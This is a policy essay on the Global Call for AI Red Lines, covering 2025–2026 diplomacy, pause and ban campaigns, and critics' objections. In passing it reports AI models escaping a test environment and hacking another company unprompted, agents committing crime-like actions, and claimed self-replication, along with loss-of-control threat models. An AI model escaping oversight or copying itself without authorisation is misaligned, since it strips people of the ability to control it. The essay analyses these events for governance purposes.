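Meanwhile the organisers tried to work out what governments might agree to prohibit. They held six workshops in five countries within six months: in New York, London, Singapore and Delhi, and twice in Paris. The six areas of risk that recurred were:

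- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of control;
- offensive cyber capabilities;
- lethal autonomous weapons;
- mass manipulation;
- children's safety.

The organisers regard this as a sign that countries could agree on what is unacceptable, but they convened the workshops themselves, which weakens the evidence. They list Britain, Brazil, India, Japan and Singapore among the countries that sent representatives, but not the United States or China. Researchers from AI companies in the US and "the East" attended, but they cannot commit their governments.

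The most detailed record comes from the Athens Roundtable, an annual conference on AI and the rule of law, which met in London on 4 December 2025. Its closed session on red lines included 76 experts from 16 countries. The Future Society sorted their concerns into seven areas rather than six, combining manipulation with children's safety and adding AI control of critical infrastructure and threats to human rights and justice. It also cautioned that the specific red lines in its report had notable support but not full consensus.

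Participants shared a worry about loss of control but had difficulty turning it into a usable rule. They considered banning systems that update themselves in real time, and keeping advanced models away from the hardware they run on and from large financial services. They expected any threshold for self-improvement to be contentious because companies already use AI to improve AI. They also warned that governments might claim superficial human oversight was enough because they had to win a race against their rivals. Participants considered coordination between the United States and China a prerequisite for any universal red line in this area, and difficult to secure.

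The London participants broadly agreed that gradual progress through existing coalitions and laws was better than waiting for an ambitious treaty. They expected most governments to avoid binding international constraints for now. Countries could instead write red lines into public purchasing, financing and the rules for particular industries, or adapt model laws drafted by a UN body. For weapons of mass destruction, several participants preferred to extend the existing conventions to AI through court rulings, because a new treaty might be weaker.

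Ten weeks after the launch, experts gathered by one of the organisers doubted that the binding part of the plan was feasible soon. One proposal would have governments set acceptable levels of risk and license independent certifiers to check AI models against them. A developer whose models failed could lose its licence to operate. A single country could start this without a treaty, although its companies would face rules that foreign competitors did not. The experts still saw a use for summits, where governments could announce red lines on specific issues before settling every legal and technical detail.

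### From Delhi to Geneva

India's summit in February 2026 was the first scheduled opportunity for governments to endorse specific red lines. The call's organisers held a workshop there, and their FAQ cites the summit as a sign of growing interest in international cooperation. But their list of existing red lines, updated after the summit, includes nothing that governments endorsed in Delhi. The organisers had good reason to publicise such an endorsement, so its absence from the list is good evidence that governments endorsed no specific lines there.

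The scientific panel was set up, with Bengio as co-chair. The organisers cite no brief from the panel on red lines in their account of progress since the launch. They do mention the 2026 International AI Safety Report, a separate publication that describes red lines as an emerging idea in governance.

Some of their other evidence of momentum is doubtful. They write that leaders including Chinese premier Li Qiang, US Vice President JD Vance and Pope Francis have supported binding international guardrails. Francis died five months before the launch, so his support cannot have resulted from the campaign, and the claim about Vance is hard to reconcile with his government's position at the UN.

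Relations between the United States and China mattered more than any workshop. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed the need for guardrails on AI at a summit in 2026, according to the FAQ, which reports no agreement from the talks. The mood at other meetings was poor enough that Brookings titled its July briefing *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

The Global Dialogue in Geneva in July was supposed to supply the list of red lines for the General Assembly. On 7 September the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, was still calling for agreed international red lines (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). When the General Assembly met later that month, Guterres asked for work towards a framework to manage AI risks. Governments had therefore probably not agreed on a list in July.

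### France takes loss of control to the Security Council

On 22 September 2026, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). This is the strongest official support so far, and the closest thing yet to the coalition of the willing that the organisers had imagined. Mandatory testing could show whether a system has crossed a line, but governments would still have to decide where the line is and what happens to a system that fails.

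Trump addressed the General Assembly the same day. Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that he ruled out American support for any "globalist scheme" to control AI. French President Emmanuel Macron called for stronger oversight and the capacity to audit models, but also acknowledged a global race to build frontier AI that France intended to take part in.

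On 23 September, France used its Security Council presidency to convene a meeting on AI and international security. Stanciuc, citing the monitoring group Security Council Report, called it the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Bengio told ambassadors that AI agents had taken "actions that would be crimes if committed by a human". He rejected the companies' claim that competition forces them to keep going, and urged governments to license the most advanced systems.

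The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic agreed that governments had to act. Sam Altman warned that humanity could lose control of the future to AI. Dario Amodei asked countries to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify which models can do this, and to set common standards for testing, as Borenstein and Peltz reported in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be* (2026). His request amounts to a single red line with verification. A year earlier, Jackson had noted that neither Altman nor Amodei had signed the Global Call.

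The Council's five permanent members disagreed about what to do. Their positions in the table come from Borenstein and Peltz and from 尚 and 谭 (2026), *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a report in Chinese for the state news agency.

| Permanent member | What its representative wanted |
|---|---|
| France | Common rules within the UN, stronger oversight and a global governance mechanism |
| United Kingdom | A single set of global standards for safe AI development, pursued through the G20 in 2027 |
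| China | Closer international cooperation that gives development and security equal weight |
| Russia | Human control of AI, with each state deciding on its own controls and any talks kept between governments and based on consensus |
| United States | No pause and no new global governance structure |

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, stated the American position on the same day that Senator Sanders unveiled his bill to ban superintelligence. China's position is compatible with red lines but does not commit China to any. Any one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto a binding resolution. If wider talks required consensus, as Russia insists, every participant would have a veto there too.

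However, the organisers' plan did not depend on the Security Council. No state has a veto in the General Assembly, and the countries behind the 22 September statement could have opened treaty talks among themselves. US opposition therefore does not fully explain why neither first step had been taken by early December. It does reduce what those steps would achieve, because a treaty without the United States would not directly bind the American companies whose agents had caused alarm that summer.

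The US government was more willing to talk to China than to accept a global body. Before Xi's state visit that week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments had discussed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. This would let each side warn the other after something went wrong, but would not stop either from building a dangerous system. It could still be useful for red lines. The London participants thought a record of incidents would help governments see where a limit was needed and whether someone was approaching it.

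### The agreements of November 2026

On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share warnings about serious incidents, according to Stanciuc in The Next Web. The text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

The decision closest to a red line came from a UN arms conference in Geneva on 21 November. After 13 years of discussion, governments agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reports that experts have two years to write the rules and that governments have yet to decide whether they will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement,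 and Russia also resisted binding rules.

In September 2025, Guterres wanted a binding ban on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026. These weapons were among the most familiar of the organisers' examples, and diplomats already had a forum devoted to them. If this red line took 13 years to reach the drafting stage, red lines on self-improvement or self-copying were unlikely to be in force within 15 months. The comparison isn't exact, because armies want autonomous weapons, whereas no government wants an AI system it cannot stop. But governments do want the more capable systems that might become uncontrollable, so restraint would still conflict with military or economic advantage.

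Two days later, at the end of a special summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres urged states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. Prime Minister Mia Mottley said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep the most advanced models under human control, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). For many of the countries at the summit, access to computing power was as pressing as control over models developed by others. The summit's own document, the Bridgetown Call to Action, asks governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South.

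Guterres's new date falls almost eleven months after the Global Call's deadline, and a framework for managing risks need not prohibit anything. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that he is stepping down after a decade, at a critical moment for AI governance. He won't be in office to press for the framework, so his successor will have to decide how much effort to put into his request.

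France's UN ambassador, Jérôme Bonnafont, told the Security Council in November that decisions about human life, war and peace must stay under human control, as Kilani reported in *La France appelle à un encadrement international renforcé de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026). He also argued that no state or company could deal with the risks alone.

The last major meeting before the deadline is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The London participants listed it among the year's opportunities, but its host is the United States, whose president promised in September to encourage AI, "not rein it in". Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, has said that controlling AI will be central to the discussions.

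## How did the organisers deal with people who want a pause or a ban?

The organisers treated people who want a pause or a ban as allies. They accepted these people as signatories, shared a stage with them and later contributed to a model treaty published by the Future of Life Institute (FLI). But they kept both a pause and a prohibition of superintelligence out of the campaign's demands. Segerie went further under his own name in August 2026, when he urged Anthropic to announce a pause, even a short and symbolic one.

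### Campaigners who signed the Global Call

PauseAI is one of the organisations that signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, although it wants governments to halt all training of the most powerful AI systems. Conjecture, a London AI company whose chief executive, Connor Leahy, campaigns against the race to superintelligence, signed too. Three of the individual signatories are just as closely associated with stronger demands:

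- Max Tegmark is president of FLI, which organised both the 2023 pause letter and the Statement on Superintelligence.
- Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that nobody will be able to control superintelligent AI.
- Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of how AI might develop. In one of them, the United States and China agree to delay superhuman AI from 2030 to 2040, according to CeSIA's *Attachez vos ceintures*, a newsletter from July 2026.

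The organisers review each signature before publishing it, so they knew whose support they were accepting. They also accepted signatures from senior staff at companies whose AI training a pause would stop, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ian Goodfellow, a principal scientist at Google DeepMind. Pachocki and PauseAI would probably not have signed the same text if it had asked for a halt to training.

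The organisers say in their FAQ that its answers may not reflect every signatory's views, and that the campaign does not focus on endorsing any specific red line. PauseAI may therefore have signed without considering red lines sufficient, and Pachocki did not commit himself to stopping any of OpenAI's training runs by signing.

FLI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and ControlAI are not among the organisations that signed. FLI clearly did not oppose the call, since Tegmark signed personally and its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, spoke publicly in favour of it. The absence of MIRI and ControlAI is harder to interpret. They may have disagreed with the text, or nobody may have asked them to sign.

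### People who signed both texts

At least eight people signed both the Global Call and the Statement on Superintelligence. In the release for the Statement's launch, Hardin names seven of them: Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Mary Robinson, the economist Daron Acemoğlu, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the actor Stephen Fry. Kokotajlo, the eighth, called the Statement "basically common sense" but accepted that it was not a detailed policy proposal, according to *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, a commentary on the launch. Bengio, Russell and Harari had also signed FLI's 2023 pause letter.

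Those three also explained their support for each of the two later campaigns.

| Signatory | In support of the Global Call | In support of the Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio | Red lines are "a crucial step" towards preventing unacceptable risks | Scientists must work out how to design AI that is incapable of harming people before anyone can advance safely towards superintelligence |
| Harari | People must agree on clear red lines before AI reshapes society beyond their understanding | Superintelligence is "completely unnecessary", because controllable tools can deliver AI's benefits |
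| Russell | World powers must act decisively so that highly capable AI is not the last event in human history | Developers should have to take adequate safety measures, given their own warnings about extinction |

None of the three presented one demand as a replacement for the other. They differ on whether anyone should ever build superintelligence. Bengio described conditions for advancing towards it, while Harari saw no need for it. Fry agreed with Harari and called it "a frontier too far". The Statement allows for both views because it makes the prohibition conditional without saying whether anyone will ever meet the conditions.

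Tegmark defended the Statement much as Segerie had defended the Global Call. When critics complained that nobody had explained how a prohibition would work, he answered that people had rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, would have written a different statement, but he supported this one because he did not want to quarrel over small differences. The organisers of the Global Call relied on the same attitude when they asked PauseAI's supporters and OpenAI's staff to accept one general text.

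The Statement had less support than the Global Call among senior people at the AI companies. *Open letter demands halt to superintelligence development*, a technology newsletter reposted on Stephen's Lighthouse, reported that no leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI or Meta had signed the Statement, although an OpenAI employee, Leo Gao, had. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic did not sign the Global Call either, but OpenAI's chief scientist did, which suggests that some senior people in the industry found red lines easier to support than a prohibition.

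FLI had more success than the Global Call in recruiting Americans who rarely sign the same letters. Its signatories included the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, the Democratic congressman Don Beyer, the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who had chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Global Call's organisers gave more prominence to people whom diplomats would know, such as the former Colombian president Juan Manuel Santos, the former Italian prime minister Enrico Letta and Csaba Kőrösi, a former president of the UN General Assembly.

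The Statement and the Global Call had different audiences as well as different signatories. FLI launched the Statement with a poll of Americans, in which 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the current unregulated development. The organisers of the Global Call needed support from ministers, who have to consider what other governments will accept.

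### A shared panel in New York

In late September 2025, Aguirre joined Segerie and Niki Iliadis on a panel about red lines at AI Safety Connect, held alongside the UN General Assembly. Nicolas Miailhe and Cyrus Hodes, who co-founded The Future Society, had started the AI Safety Connect series, and Miailhe is still The Future Society's non-executive chair. It was therefore a friendly event for the Global Call's organisers, and Aguirre, a senior figure at FLI, was one of their main speakers.

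Aguirre supported the Global Call in his keynote. "Certain systems should not be built or deployed," he said, according to Communications of the ACM. He endorsed red lines as hard constraints on what AI agents can do, and described the call as "a very strong consensus". He said scientists had to share their knowledge with politicians, who had to agree on acceptable boundaries.

On the panel, Iliadis asked whether red lines would "stop innovation", as many people fear. Aguirre replied that unregulated development was not the same as progress and that people could choose a safer kind of AI. In his keynote, he had criticised the picture of AI as a train on a single track, where people can choose only the speed. A pause affects only speed, so this argument supports red lines and a prohibition of superintelligence better than a general slowdown. The argument also matches FLI's position a month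 later, when Aguirre promoted the Statement as a choice of controllable tools over AI designed to replace people.

### A ban on superintelligence as one possible red line

Segerie's clearest statement about a ban came in an exchange on the forum LessWrong. A critic had complained that the examples in the FAQ looked like ordinary targets for regulation, with no clear trigger. Segerie answered that the call was only the first step and that finding the best red lines was the second. He then offered four "more aggressive red lines":

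- No one may deploy an AI system that has a non-trivial probability of killing everyone. An international institution would choose the experts who estimate the probability.
- No one may develop superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and ...".
- A company must halt development once its AI can fully automate AI research or otherwise crosses OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement, and may resume only after specifying adequate safeguards.
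- A company must do the same once its AI reaches OpenAI's "critical" level in cybersecurity.

The second item on Segerie's list is a conditional ban on superintelligence. He took it from a letter associated with the Vatican, although the words he quoted closely match the first condition in FLI's Statement. They leave out FLI's second condition, strong public buy-in, so Segerie's version would let scientists lift the ban without public support.

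Each of the last two items would impose a pause on a company only once its model reaches a specified ability. PauseAI wants to halt training in advance because it doesn't trust developers to notice the danger in time. Segerie's two lines depend on someone measuring the ability correctly and stopping the company when it appears.

The first item has a different weakness. It covers only deployment, so a laboratory could build an AI system capable of killing everyone as long as it did not release the system. Fortune reported that one of the two OpenAI models that escaped from a test environment in July 2026 was still unreleased. A ban on deployment would not have prevented that model from causing harm.

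Segerie wrote this list in an online argument, and the organisers did not add the conditional ban to the campaign's examples. Still, the list shows that their definition of a red line can include a prohibition of superintelligence. Segerie also seems to prefer plain prohibitions to more attractive alternatives. In a post against plans for a shared international AI laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre, he complained that "Let's build together!" is easier to sell than "we need to ban".

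CeSIA's research agenda of November 2025 was closer to an official document, since it described itself as CeSIA's work and invited others to join. One of its projects was to write treaty language that governments could adopt immediately. The agenda named MIRI's draft treaty, which would halt large training runs, as one of two interesting first drafts that lawyers could adapt. It mentioned the same treaty when discussing how governments should respond if someone crosses a red line, with options ranging from taxes to MIRI's severe protective measures.

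A lawyer could adapt the inspection clauses in MIRI's proposed treaty without endorsing its halt to training. The agenda also placed any useful red line before the point of no return, which was a reason to study a treaty designed to stop development early. The organisers published these ideas on a forum for AI safety researchers. The text they asked former presidents to sign mentioned neither MIRI nor a ban.

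### What the organisations have endorsed

Russell is the only one of the organisers' leading figures with a clear public position on the Statement on Superintelligence. He signed it but said it was not a ban in the usual sense. He signed as an individual, so his signature does not commit the Center for Human-Compatible AI.

Neither CeSIA nor The Future Society appears to have endorsed or criticised the Statement as an organisation. The Future Society's follow-up work has stayed close to the original campaign. The closed sessions at its December 2025 conference in London prioritised finding diplomatic routes to what it called "measurable and enforceable red line thresholds" and preparing for serious AI incidents. Neither task requires a position on a general pause.

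CeSIA has worked directly with the Statement's organisers. More than 25 governance specialists helped FLI draft the model treaty it published in July 2026. CeSIA contributed expertise on the red lines, including bans on autonomous cyberweapons, on AI that helps develop weapons of mass destruction and on bypassing human control. It presented this work as a continuation of the Global Call, because prohibitions need institutions to enforce them. CeSIA did not mention a prohibition of superintelligence when it described its contribution.

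CeSIA has also collected evidence that people who want a slowdown could use. It commissioned a poll from OpinionWay, which found that only 8% of French respondents wanted to accelerate AI development in France and Europe. According to CeSIA's *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l’IA*, 42% wanted to slow it sharply or pause it temporarily. That figure combines two policies, so it doesn't show how many people would support a pause. CeSIA presented the result as one that French politicians should take seriously and emphasised that distrust of the AI race crosses party lines.

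CeSIA's own demands in July 2026 were more conventional. On 9 July it joined six other European organisations, Bengio, Russell and Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's negotiators on the EU's AI Act, in an open letter asking the president of the European Commission to enforce the Act. CeSIA repeated the request in a newsletter later that month, after OpenAI had disclosed the escape of its models. It also compared AI with aviation, where European rules require manufacturers to keep the probability of any failure that could destroy a large aircraft below one in a billion per flight hour, whereas AI companies choose their own thresholds and assess themselves.

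The comparison with aviation could lead to a pause if regulators applied it strictly, since no AI company can demonstrate a risk close to one in a billion. CeSIA didn't draw that conclusion, but it did write that nobody would benefit from winning the AI race with current safety guarantees. The same newsletter reported that Nobel laureates, former heads of state and religious leaders had signed a declaration in Rome calling for the means to slow down advanced AI and for a ban on AI in nuclear command. CeSIA listed the declaration as news and did not say whether it agreed.

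### Segerie's call for companies to pause

Segerie's own position became more demanding after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its models had escaped. No person had directed the models to hack another company, and CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026) described the escape as the first publicly known case of its kind.

Segerie saw the incident as a "warning shot", an accident serious enough to persuade politicians to act before something worse happens. Nine days before the disclosure, he had argued that such an event leads to regulation only if somebody makes use of it. CeSIA then activated a plan it had prepared for this situation. Segerie thought the field was reacting far too slowly, and advised other AI governance organisations to drop everything and spend at least a full day on the incident.

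Segerie expected that, by default, the US government would tighten export controls after a pause and OpenAI would resume training with slightly better safeguards. He pointed out that on 20 July OpenAI had itself declared its safeguards for models that work on long tasks to be "adequate". If a company decides when its own pause ends, outsiders cannot tell whether it has solved the problem or merely become impatient. Segerie therefore called for clearer red lines and written requirements for lifting a pause.

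PauseAI and FLI had already published such requirements, but in very general terms. Segerie wanted specifications precise enough to show that a modest improvement by OpenAI was not enough.

By mid-August, the demand for a pause no longer came only from campaigners. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had asked for the "tools" to slow down, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The most urgent warning shot yet* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the company had paused training and said that society might need time to adapt to the new capabilities. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models for release, and its largest planned run of this kind remained on hold. Albergotti wrote on 19 August in *OpenAI needs to hit pause* (2026) that OpenAI was slowing its work on frontier models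 because of safety concerns.

Segerie wanted Anthropic to follow OpenAI. He accused Anthropic of "defecting", a game theory term for gaining by not cooperating, because it had not announced even a symbolic pause despite disclosing security incidents of its own. Altman had said he believed other leading companies would act similarly, so a pause by Anthropic could have brought OpenAI's unilateral decision closer to coordination. Segerie argued that even a week's pause would help to make pausing normal and would test whether the companies were serious about pacing AI development.

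Earlier in 2026, Segerie had defended Anthropic, writing that the field of AI safety was in a much better position with Anthropic in the lead than it would have been with OpenAI ahead. His complaint was more about politics than about rules, and he accepted that Anthropic's safety policy did not require it to pause, even though the policy commits the company to matching a competitor's efforts to reduce risk for highly capable models.

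Anthropic could instead have published its safety standard and let outsiders verify its compliance. Segerie said he would accept this, but he considered a lack of political will the main obstacle and did not expect a published standard to change that. He argued that announcing a standard requires little sacrifice, whereas "a pause costs something" and would therefore make international news. He also warned that the sacrifice required for a pause would only grow.

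This request partly conflicts with his demand for clear conditions, because a one-week pause ends on a set date whether or not the company has fixed anything. Its direct effect on safety would be negligible, as Segerie acknowledges by calling it "symbolic". The case for it depends on whether a short, easy pause makes a longer one more likely. It could also make one less likely, if companies take credit for the week and politicians conclude that the problem is under control.

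Segerie also asked for far less than PauseAI, which wants a worldwide treaty. He asked one company to stop voluntarily and briefly. He published the request as his personal opinion, and the organisers did not change the Global Call to include it.

The organisers had a practical reason to keep the red lines separate from demands for a pause. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development and more time for testing and monitoring. *L'Europe entre dans le débat sur la sécurité de l'IA* (Heine, 2026) reports that European governments responded on 14 September, and that Germany rejected a pause because it would mean falling behind. Germany could still agree to prohibit AI from launching nuclear weapons or copying itself without permission. If the Global Call had included Segerie's view on pauses, German ministers would have had an easy reason to refuse it.

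## What do critics who want stronger limits say against the call?

Critics who share the organisers' fears complain that the Global Call asks for limits without saying what they are or what should happen when someone crosses one. Nearly all of this criticism comes from individuals, mainly on LessWrong. The four best-known groups campaigning for a pause or a ban are PauseAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute (FLI). None of them appears to have criticised the call publicly, and PauseAI signed it.

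MIRI's own plan implies that red lines would be too little, although the plan is an alternative to the Global Call rather than a critique of it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose halting dangerous advances in AI while leaving people free to use today's safe applications. The halt would apply before anyone knew which dangerous ability was coming next, whereas a red line covers only what governments have named.

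PauseAI's leaders argued in 2026 that a popular movement needs "one clear, defensible demand" and cannot rally behind a carefully hedged list of policies. They were explaining their own demand for a pause, though the same reasoning could count against a letter that names no red line. They added that an organised public would help any serious safety policy.

The individual critics want different things. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wanted lines precise enough for everyone to see when someone has crossed them. David Manheim, who researches risks from advanced technology, wants lines that governments enforce. Only one reader came close to asking for a ban, by asking why the organisers' examples didn't include superintelligence. Most of these critics would therefore accept a red line that met their standards.

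### Three bad red lines

Habryka said he was glad about the project overall, but complained that "none of these lines seem very red to me". He had read through the campaign's website looking for a specific line and eventually given up. To show how little the text committed anyone to, he parodied its request as one for governments to agree to "govern AI well" by the end of 2026. He allowed that even this would show that the signatories care more about AI than about causes for which they have issued no call.

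When Segerie pointed him to the examples in the FAQ, Habryka made up three more prohibitions that he considered terrible. They would forbid companies to deploy AI systems that:

- threaten the jobs of any substantial fraction of the population;
- communicate inaccurate things or serve as propaganda tools;
- take water from nearby communities that are short of it.

Habryka argued that nothing in the organisers' definition of a red line separates his three invented examples from those in the FAQ. If a definition covers bad policies as easily as good ones, a signature under it shows little about what the signatory wants. He sees a red line as a clear threshold that triggers drastic action by regulators when someone crosses it. The table shows whether his three examples and three of the organisers' set a clear threshold.

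| Prohibition | Whose example | What would count as crossing it |
|---|---|---|
| AI that threatens many people's jobs | Habryka | Unclear: how many jobs, and how serious a threat? |
| AI that is inaccurate or spreads propaganda | Habryka | Almost anything, since every chatbot makes mistakes |
| AI that takes scarce water | Habryka | Unclear: how much water, and how short must the community be? |
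| AI that helps develop weapons of mass destruction | The organisers | Unclear: how much help? |
| AI control of nuclear launches | The organisers | A state gives launch authority to an AI system |
| AI that passes for a human without disclosure | The organisers | A company does not tell users that they are talking to AI |

Habryka's claim that almost none of the organisers' examples are clear goes too far. He is right that the weapons example is unclear, since it is no clearer than the ones he made up, but an inspector would know what to look for with the last two.

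Segerie replied that the campaign differed from a generic call for regulation because it asks for an international agreement, "not your local Californian regulation". It also wants hard prohibitions, so a company could not comply just by testing its models and carrying on. The letter lists the risks to prevent, proposes to make companies' existing thresholds consistent, and demands enforcement by a fixed date.

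This reply doesn't rule out Habryka's line on jobs. Governments could write it into an international agreement as a hard prohibition with a shared threshold, such as a tenth of all jobs. The letter lists mass unemployment as a danger, along with widespread disinformation, the subject of his second line. Only the water line falls outside the letter's list. The jobs line instead fails the requirement that a risk be "universally unacceptable", because many governments want the productivity that automation brings. The organisers' definition therefore relies on future negotiators to separate good lines from bad ones.

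The definition rules out some regulation, although Habryka had trouble thinking of any. For example, a law that makes AI companies publish their safety tests is not a red line, because it forbids no use or behaviour. The World Economic Forum article on red lines also separates them from ordinary rules by recommending lines that companies would find hard to comply with. Developers would need system-wide monitoring and rigorous testing, not just a simple filter on a model's answers. The article acknowledges that some of its own examples may lack the properties it recommends.

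Segerie answered that the letter was only a first step. The best support for this is the list of "more aggressive" lines he offered Habryka in the same exchange. One of them, OpenAI's "critical" level in cybersecurity, meets Habryka's standard because it ties a described ability to a halt in development, which shows that precise lines can be written. The organisers cite this line in the FAQ of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* to show that companies have begun putting red lines into practice, but they add that the companies' definitions would need to be harmonised and strengthened.

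### How the modest demand looked from outside

People with no stake in the LessWrong debates had the same reaction. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something* (2025) mocked the campaign in its headline and summed up the request as "Let's just agree to something. Anything." The article noted that the organisers were firm only about the three pillars of a future treaty and left the details, which were the hard part, to governments.

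Marcus had signed the letter, and some of his readers asked him where the draft agreement was. One argued that if the signatories had not written the lines down, the task must be impossible. Another tried to write a red line, proposing that no AI agent should act in a critical situation without a human in the loop. A third asked how that would apply to self-driving cars, which make dangerous decisions continuously. The second reader conceded that such cars might be justified if they had fewer serious accidents than human drivers, and that laws need more nuance than a one-line rule. The exchange supports Segerie's decision to leave the wording to a dedicated negotiation, but it also suggests that the negotiation would be long.

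The vague wording was meant to attract broad support, but it did not win over the US government. Transformer judged at the launch that American opposition made the letter unlikely to change how governments regulate AI. It quoted the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which criticizes "burdensome regulations" and also "vague 'codes of conduct'" from international bodies. A more specific letter might have avoided the complaint about vagueness, but not the one about burdensome regulations.

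Segerie defended the campaign's publicity. He thought 300 media mentions of Nobel laureates wanting global AI regulation were "already pretty good, even if the policy never gets realized". This partly answers Habryka, since politicians are more likely to act on a subject that respected people have put in the news. But the message Segerie describes is almost the same as the one in Habryka's parody. The laureates could have used the attention to ask for something specific, although fewer might then have signed.

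### Lines that AI has arguably crossed

Habryka also thought AI had already crossed several of the organisers' example lines. Besides help with weapons of mass destruction, he named mass surveillance and AI that passes for human, both of which are already common. He could not see what it meant to call these red lines.

Manheim listed examples of this complaint in *Smokey, This is not 'Nam* (2026), which responds partly to the Global Call. The first is chemical weapons, where he thinks AI has long since crossed the line and companies are ignoring it. Anthropic's safety threshold covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the company says it focuses mainly on biological risks such as pandemics. OpenAI had applied its precautions for "high" biological and chemical capability to a model without definitive evidence that it had reached that level.

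One commenter strongly disagreed, arguing that a language model cannot supply restricted ingredients, specialised equipment or practical laboratory skill. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, spent about $30 million on its production plant. Manheim answered that suitable equipment would cost thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. The commenter replied that this would buy only enough for an assassination. Manheim's claim that models have crossed the line is therefore uncertain. But the dispute supports his other point, that people argue about whether a system has crossed a line while companies continue to deploy it.

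His second example is AI acting independently online. Early proposals for red lines treated an AI system that could browse, run code and complete tasks on its own as an obvious danger. Companies now sell such systems, with safeguards that users can switch off. Manheim cites Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. According to Reuters, it accidentally exposed private messages, the email addresses of more than 6,000 owners and over a million credentials. The Global Call would not have prevented this, because none of its examples forbids ordinary agents from working online.

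The red line on self-copying led to the same kind of dispute under the organisers' announcement, *Global call for AI red lines signed by Nobel laureates*. A reader cited a 2024 paper that claimed in its title that frontier AI systems had already surpassed the self-replicating red line. Segerie replied that the experiment showed self-copying was possible in principle, but that current systems could not yet do it "at full scale on the internet". The FAQ's example covers any system "capable of replicating" without human authorisation and sets no minimum scale, so his answer holds only if negotiators add one.

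Another reader thought the wording would also cover evolutionary algorithms, programs that copy and vary possible solutions to a problem. A third replied that such copying stays contained and that anyone can stop these programs with a few commands. Negotiators could easily agree to exempt these programs, but they would have to write the exemption into the text.

Some red lines can still be useful after they have been violated. Governments banned chemical weapons while some of them held large stockpiles, and the treaty required them to destroy what they had. A ban on mass surveillance could work similarly, because a government can stop using a system. A red line on AI behaviour is harder to apply late. Once a company has published a model for download, no regulator can recall every copy.

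A ban on AI surveillance would now be politically difficult because it would ask governments to give up something they already do. Gizmodo doubted that the United States would sign, given reports that officials were annoyed with AI companies for refusing to let them use AI for domestic surveillance. The organisers see this corporate resistance as encouraging. The FAQ of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* describes how Anthropic refused in early 2026 to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War. More than a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their own companies to keep the same limits. The case shows that a company can keep its limits under pressure, but the pressure came from a government whose signature the organisers would need.

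### Arbitrary thresholds

Habryka had a deeper reason to doubt that AI can have red lines. Models gradually get better at copying themselves, and he saw no "schelling threshold" along the way. The term comes from the economist Thomas Schelling and means a stopping point so obvious that people settle on it without negotiating. The first use of a nuclear weapon is such a point, because everybody can tell whether one has been used.

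Segerie accepted that lines on AI behaviour have a problematic grey area, but argued that people can create a threshold where none is obvious. He gave the example of the nuclear and aviation industries' risk limit of one in 10,000 per year, and said the exact number mattered less than having a limit. He feared that without one for AI, developers would reach superintelligence in small steps, none of which seemed alarming enough to make them stop.

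This is a good answer to the objection that any line would be arbitrary. Speed limits are arbitrary too, and drivers are safer with them. But the exact number matters more when a single failure could affect everyone. Suppose ten AI systems each carry an independent one in 10,000 chance per year of causing a global catastrophe. The combined risk is about one in 1,000 per year, or roughly 5% over fifty years. If regulators instead allow each system a risk of one in 1,000 per year, the combined risk over fifty years rises to about 39%. Governments could therefore agree to have a threshold and still disagree widely about how much risk it should allow.

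The comparison with aviation and nuclear power is also weak because the risk from AI is harder to measure. Engineers can test a pump or a wing, count past failures and estimate the chance of an accident. Nobody has a comparable record for AI systems that escape human control. A speed limit can be enforced even if it is arbitrary, because speed can be measured, but AI companies and regulators could dispute every estimate of the risk. The technical body that Segerie proposes to update the definitions would help if it also had to settle such disputes.

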